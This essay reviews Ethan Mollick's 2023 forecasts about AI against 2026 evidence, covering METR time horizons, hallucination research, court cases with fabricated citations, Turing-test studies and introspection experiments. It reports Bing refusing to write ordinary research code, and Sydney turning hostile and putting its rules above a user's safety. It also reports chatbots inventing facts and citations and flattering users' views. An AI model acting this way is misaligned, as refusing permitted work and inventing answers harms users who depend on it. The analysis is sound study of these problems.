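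Something like this flood did reach research based on NHANES, a large American health survey whose data anyone can download. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that linked a single factor in the survey to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. Chance associations were more likely to be reported as findings because many of the papers made no correction for the number of relationships researchers could have tried, and some used only certain years of the survey without explaining why.

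The timing and type of these papers fit Mollick's prediction, but the count does not prove that chatbots wrote them. Paper mills, which sell authorship of manufactured articles, existed before ChatGPT, and a formula for one such paper is easy to reuse by hand. Mollick was less accurate about quality. He had expected journals to face a glut of competent work, but much of the growth in this field was in studies with weak designs.

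The best papers written by AI have improved a great deal since. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) wrote that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had produced the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI, from one prompt and one piece of feedback.

### Whether people would keep the interesting work

Mollick ended his July 2023 post by saying that people were "not going to be replaced by Code Interpreter". He wrote that it would take over the annoying and repetitive parts of a job and leave the good parts, making his own time "more valuable, not less". He called this the clearest positive vision so far of what AI could mean for work and hoped other jobs could follow it.

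A reader commenting on One Useful Thing asked why Mollick assumed that AI would not also replace the more meaningful work, when he was already impressed by the software at its most basic level and OpenAI's stated goal was to build something far more capable. Mollick's sentence was defensible as a statement about one tool in 2023. The reader was objecting to treating that tool as a guide to later ones, as Mollick did under the heading "A sign of things to come".

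Mollick moved towards the reader's position as the tools changed. In November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described debating statistical method with an agent, an AI system that carries out a long task with little direction. He wrote that the human's role was shifting from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work. In 2026, One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* went further, saying that chatbots had kept people "at the center" but that AI now outperformed people in important areas of work. He also quoted OpenAI's charter on building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, much the same goal the reader had pointed to three years earlier.

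Mollick's June 2026 trial of Claude Fable 5 shows how the supervisor's role had changed since the superhero example. He asked for an interactive map of travel times from various cities. The model sent out other AI agents, which collected more than 2,200 specific flights along with rail schedules and road speeds, and wrote and tested the code over several hours. Mollick noticed that many remote places had only estimated times and told it to find real ones, much as he had caught GPT-4 filling gaps with averages in 2023. But the map involved hundreds of small decisions that he never saw, and he called his part "extremely limited". The model had done research, design and work that required taste, which are not the rote parts of the job.

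In his October 2026 post, Mollick wrote that the small weaknesses AI still has in its best areas "create large needs for humans", though perhaps only for a while. He wrote every chapter draft of his 2026 book himself and gave the website to an AI. His experience is weak evidence about who will keep the interesting tasks, because a professor can divide his work according to what he enjoys and an employed analyst usually can't.

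To show how far AI had come, Mollick cited figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Mollick wrote that AI could do a four-minute task in 2024 and 17 hours of human work by April 2026, and that this length had doubled eight times since GPT-4's release.

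The number of doublings agrees with METR's data. METR (2026) puts the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 6.9, and 17 hours is about 290 times as long, or slightly over eight doublings. The four-minute figure is for the 2023 GPT-4, though, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored five or six minutes. The 17-hour figure is less certain, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

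The doublings were not equal steps either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Roughly the first three of the eight doublings fall in that range, so they required less improvement than the later ones.

Mollick wrote in October that the benchmark had "run out". METR extended it a month later, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Mollick had mentioned other studies that suggested 17 weeks or more.

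These tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job for a day, because most jobs are messier and depend on knowledge that a new hire would lack. An automated check could have confirmed that the code in Mollick's Census paper ran and that the regressions were correct, but it would not have caught that the paper's question was pointless.

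METR's November update included some tasks that call for that sort of judgment. In one, models had to design new ways of testing AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On this evidence, the reader of 2023 was right that AI would move beyond the drudgery, but in late 2026 people were still better at some of the work of deciding what is worth finding out.

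## Warnings about false answers and chatbots that seem human

Mollick urged people to try chatbots on real work, but he also admitted that they kept fooling him. His early 2023 One Useful Thing post *How to Get an AI to Lie to You in Three Simple Steps* described three traps that he said he still fell into: asking a chatbot for more than it knows, treating it as a person, and asking it to explain itself.

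### Asking for more than the model knows

Mollick gave ChatGPT the web address of a *New Yorker* article and asked for an analysis. ChatGPT could not open web pages at the time, but its answer was so plausible that he spent a while trying to work out how it had read the article. It had guessed the topic and tone from the words in the address and made up the rest. If he mentioned that the author was Ted Chiang, it added more false details based on what it had learned about Chiang's earlier work. Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, wrote that he saw invented summaries like this fooling people every day.

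Bing could search the web and hallucinated less. It summarised one of Mollick's own papers very well, which made its next answer easier to believe. When he asked for its favourite graph, it described one in such detail that he went back to the paper to check, and he found that the paper had no graphs.

Mollick advised readers not to ask for facts the AI could not know, and to check the facts it gave them. The riskiest requests were for citations, numbers, mathematics, quotations and detailed timelines. With Bing, he told them to watch whether it had actually run a search. Even a search did not guarantee a correct answer, as Microsoft's own launch demo had shown. Willison (2023) reports in *Bing* that Dmitri Brereton checked the demo and found that Bing had made up many of the figures in a financial comparison, giving Lululemon's earnings per share as $1.65 when they were $2.00. Brereton also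 objected that a vacuum cleaner Bing had described as having a short cord was cordless, but Willison later added a correction because a corded version existed.

Mollick explained hallucination as a conflict between a chatbot's goals of pleasing the user and being accurate. He wrote that if the user insists on an answer it doesn't have, "make you happy" beats "be accurate".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces false answers to training and testing. A model can learn spelling in the first stage of training because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has no way to tell the right date from the other 364.

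The paper makes this precise with an easier task, in which the model only has to sort true statements from plausible false ones. When there are far more possible false statements than true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes. A model that could only guess would missort half the statements, so nearly everything it generated on that subject would be false. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, and it also covers a bound from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

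Companies then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, and compare it with its rivals on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating in each question how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses nine points, a guess with even odds loses four points on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9), and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

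One of their examples counts against Mollick's explanation. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A system trying to please that user would have said it didn't know. Mollick's account fits flattery better. Willison pointed to research on "sycophancy", in which models asked for an opinion tend to echo the one the user has already stated. But Mollick's practical advice also follows from the newer theory, because the more specific a fact is, the less often it is likely to appear in the training text, and the more likely the model is to guess.

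In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, without checking the citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them both, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases in which courts have dealt with hallucinated material. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin doesn't think the total is large, "all things considered".

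Users still need to check the answers that specialist tools give. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found legal research systems with built-in search still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts some errors of this kind, because the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

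Mollick also saw a benefit in hallucination. In the One Useful Thing post *Feats to astonish and amaze*, he wrote that the most astonishing things AI did seemed to rely on hallucination, because a system that makes things up can also connect unlikely ideas. In another post, *Automating creativity*, he suggested asking AI for a made-up interview between a product designer and a dentist as a source of ideas. In his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, he called this "the paradox of AI creativity", since the feature that makes the models unreliable for factual work also makes them useful.

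Mollick had evidence that the models were creative. In a contest at Wharton, 35 of the 40 ideas that judges rated best came from GPT-4 and five from students. But that doesn't show that creativity requires false statements. Users who ask for an interview with an invented dentist know that the dentist isn't real. The harm comes when a model presents an invention as fact, and a model could learn to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday and still write the interview. A commenter quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) described the trade-off more carefully, writing that clamping down on hallucinations made Bing "super-boring", but that it shouldn't sound so confident when it was guessing. Users can also mistake the results of a creative exercise for facts. The dentist's complaints are guesses, so an entrepreneur who counts them as market research has no more evidence than before.

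### Treating the chatbot as a person

The second trap had become famous that February, when Microsoft let the public try its Bing chatbot. Users soon discovered its internal code name, Sydney, and posted conversations in which it sounded hostile or distressed. In one that Willison reproduced, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022. When the user said it was 2023, Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It later demanded an apology and added, "I have been a good Bing." It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Microsoft soon toned down the personality and limited the length of chats.

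Mollick had a milder version of this experience when Bing would not write the code for his research task. He wrote in One Useful Thing that it kept refusing "in ways that felt increasingly personal", though he had not tried to provoke it. He knew that it was "basically auto-completing a dialog" and insisted that there was "no 'there' there", but he found this very hard to remember in the middle of an argument, and he wrote that Bing "kept fooling" him.

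His explanation was that a chatbot plays whatever part the conversation leads it into. If a user confesses to accidentally stealing a penguin, it can act as a supportive friend or, with a little prompting, a stern moralist who wants the thief to surrender. A user who talks about freedom and revenge may get a vengeful freedom fighter. Users can cause this without meaning to. An angry line is a likely continuation of a quarrel, and each time the *Avatar* fan corrected Bing, the conversation looked more like one.

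This explains the behaviour but doesn't stop people from reacting to it. Mollick admitted that he felt anxious when he "upset" Bing and felt bad for it when it apologised. He said he had no good solution, and that reminding himself nobody was there "doesn't help much".

His use of the word "lie" may also have encouraged people to see chatbots as human, since lying implies an intention to deceive. Willison, who used the word too, agreed that it treated the models too much like people but thought the clarity was worth it. He argued that new users urgently needed to know that chatbots give false answers, and that convincing them the systems weren't sentient could come later.

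Mollick predicted in February 2023 that people would "absolutely be fooled by AIs into thinking they are talking to other people". Jones and Bergen (2024) tested this with the model he was writing about in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program and then guessed which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, so the paper's title overstates the result. Still, GPT-4 fooled more than half of its partners even though they knew they might be talking to a machine.

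In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used a harder format. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the human, so judges would choose an indistinguishable program half the time. Some of the models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

| Program | Told to play the character? | Judges picked it as the human |
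|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played the character, judges picked it as the human over the real person almost three times out of four. They usually picked the real person when it was told to pass as human but given no character. The result supports Mollick's forecast and his point about role-playing, since a few lines about a character greatly improved the model's results. It is weaker evidence about the "sophisticated scams" he wondered about, because the typical game lasted about four minutes and eight messages, and a scammer may need to keep up the deception for weeks.

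Mollick experienced a different illusion with Bing. He knew he was talking to software but responded to it as a person anyway. Recent lawsuits concern this kind of illusion. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, who said that ChatGPT was coaching people to commit suicide "all while pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

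These are allegations, and lawsuits can't show how common such cases are among ChatGPT's users. If they are true, though, the harm did not depend on anyone mistaking ChatGPT for a human. Telling people they are talking to a machine would then do little to protect them, as Mollick had found from his own experience.

His argument was weaker when he wrote that it is easy to see chatbots as sentient "even when they can't be". He asserted that they can't be sentient because they are text prediction machines, but how a chatbot produces words doesn't settle whether it has any experience. A reader replied under his Bing post that plenty of people could fit that description too. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about errors, that a model's producing one word at a time matters no more statistically than the fact that human speakers do so.

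Sydney's claims to be sad and scared don't settle whether it had feelings, because a model trained on human writing will produce such sentences in the right context whether or not it feels anything. Some researchers now treat the question as open. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tests whether models can report on their own internal states but explicitly leaves aside whether they have subjective experience.

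### Asking the chatbot to explain itself

To illustrate the third trap, Mollick had an AI invent chess ratings for fantasy characters and then asked it to justify them. Its reasons sounded plausible but, he wrote, had no connection to how it had produced the ratings. He concluded that a chatbot has no way of explaining its decisions "or even knowing what those decisions were", and that asking for an explanation will "guarantee a lie". He repeated the argument almost word for word in *Co-Intelligence*.

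There is good evidence for a weaker version of this. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the internal mechanisms they use to do calculations, and sometimes claim knowledge they don't have or deny knowledge they do. Their training text is full of people explaining themselves, so a model can produce a convincing explanation without examining its own computation. If asked how it added two numbers, it might describe carrying the one because people explain addition that way, even if it computed the sum differently.

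But an explanation that doesn't come from self-examination can still be true. Suppose a model gives a wizard a high chess rating and then generates the explanation that wizards are wise. The link between wizards and wisdom in its training text may well have raised the rating, so the explanation could be right even if the model produced it only because it sounded plausible. Lindsey treats accuracy and grounding as separate requirements. A grounded report would change if the internal state changed. Mollick's chess example suggests that the explanation was ungrounded, which is a good reason to distrust it but doesn't prove it false.

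Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's internal state directly. To create a pattern for "all caps", for example, he recorded the model's internal activity while it processed text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. When he injected the concept at the best point and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named it about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false-alarm rate close to zero. The models also reported the thought before it had affected anything they wrote, so they could not have worked it out by reading their own answers.

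Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on Mollick's claim that a model cannot know what it decided. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the answer, it said the word was intentional. The model was therefore using a trace of its earlier state, which Mollick had said it could not do. It was also easy to fool, since it had not intended to say "bread" in either case.

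Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and says failures "remain the norm". Even when a model correctly names an injected concept, it may make up the rest of its description. Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in openly available models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Lederman and Mahowald are investigating a simpler explanation, that a model only detects that the text it is reading looks unusual given the altered activity.

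Lindsey did not test the GPT-4 of 2023, and the most capable models he tested generally did best, so Mollick may have been closer to the truth about the chatbots he was using. Mollick's warning still holds for most everyday use. Because users can't tell the occasional grounded report from the many invented ones, they are better off judging a chatbot's stated reasons as a new argument than accepting them as a record of how it reached its answer.

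### False answers in 2026

On his first day with Bing, Mollick had dismissed the common view that AI's false answers would limit its usefulness, writing in One Useful Thing that this view ignored how quickly the field was changing. In the courts, the problem grew for years before it eased. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that judges around the world had issued about 712 decisions on hallucinated content, about 90% of them in 2025.

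The number of cases has fallen during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. By 23 November he had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The latest figure will probably rise. Charlotin's total includes 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government reported in the last days of 2025, which suggests that he finds many cases late. The database also measures how often courts catch fabricated material, which depends on how many people use AI and how carefully they check its output. Use by lawyers seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people are using AI and courts are catching fewer fake cases, either the models are inventing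 less or people are checking more.

The errors that remain are harder to catch. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Looking up the citations would not expose these mistakes, because the cases are real.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November, Mollick (2026) described a similar change. He wrote that AI was still uneven, but that the unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. But when he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model produced confident readings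 that did not consider what Auden had said about them, and it did not detect the omission. Checking the facts, as he advised in 2023, would not have caught this.

In *Co-Existence*, a book published three weeks before that post, Mollick (2026) still lists knowing when to say "I don't know" among the things that people find easy and AI does badly. The two statements are compatible because a model that has learned or looks up more facts will reach the limits of its knowledge less often and so hallucinate less, even if it is no better at recognising those limits.
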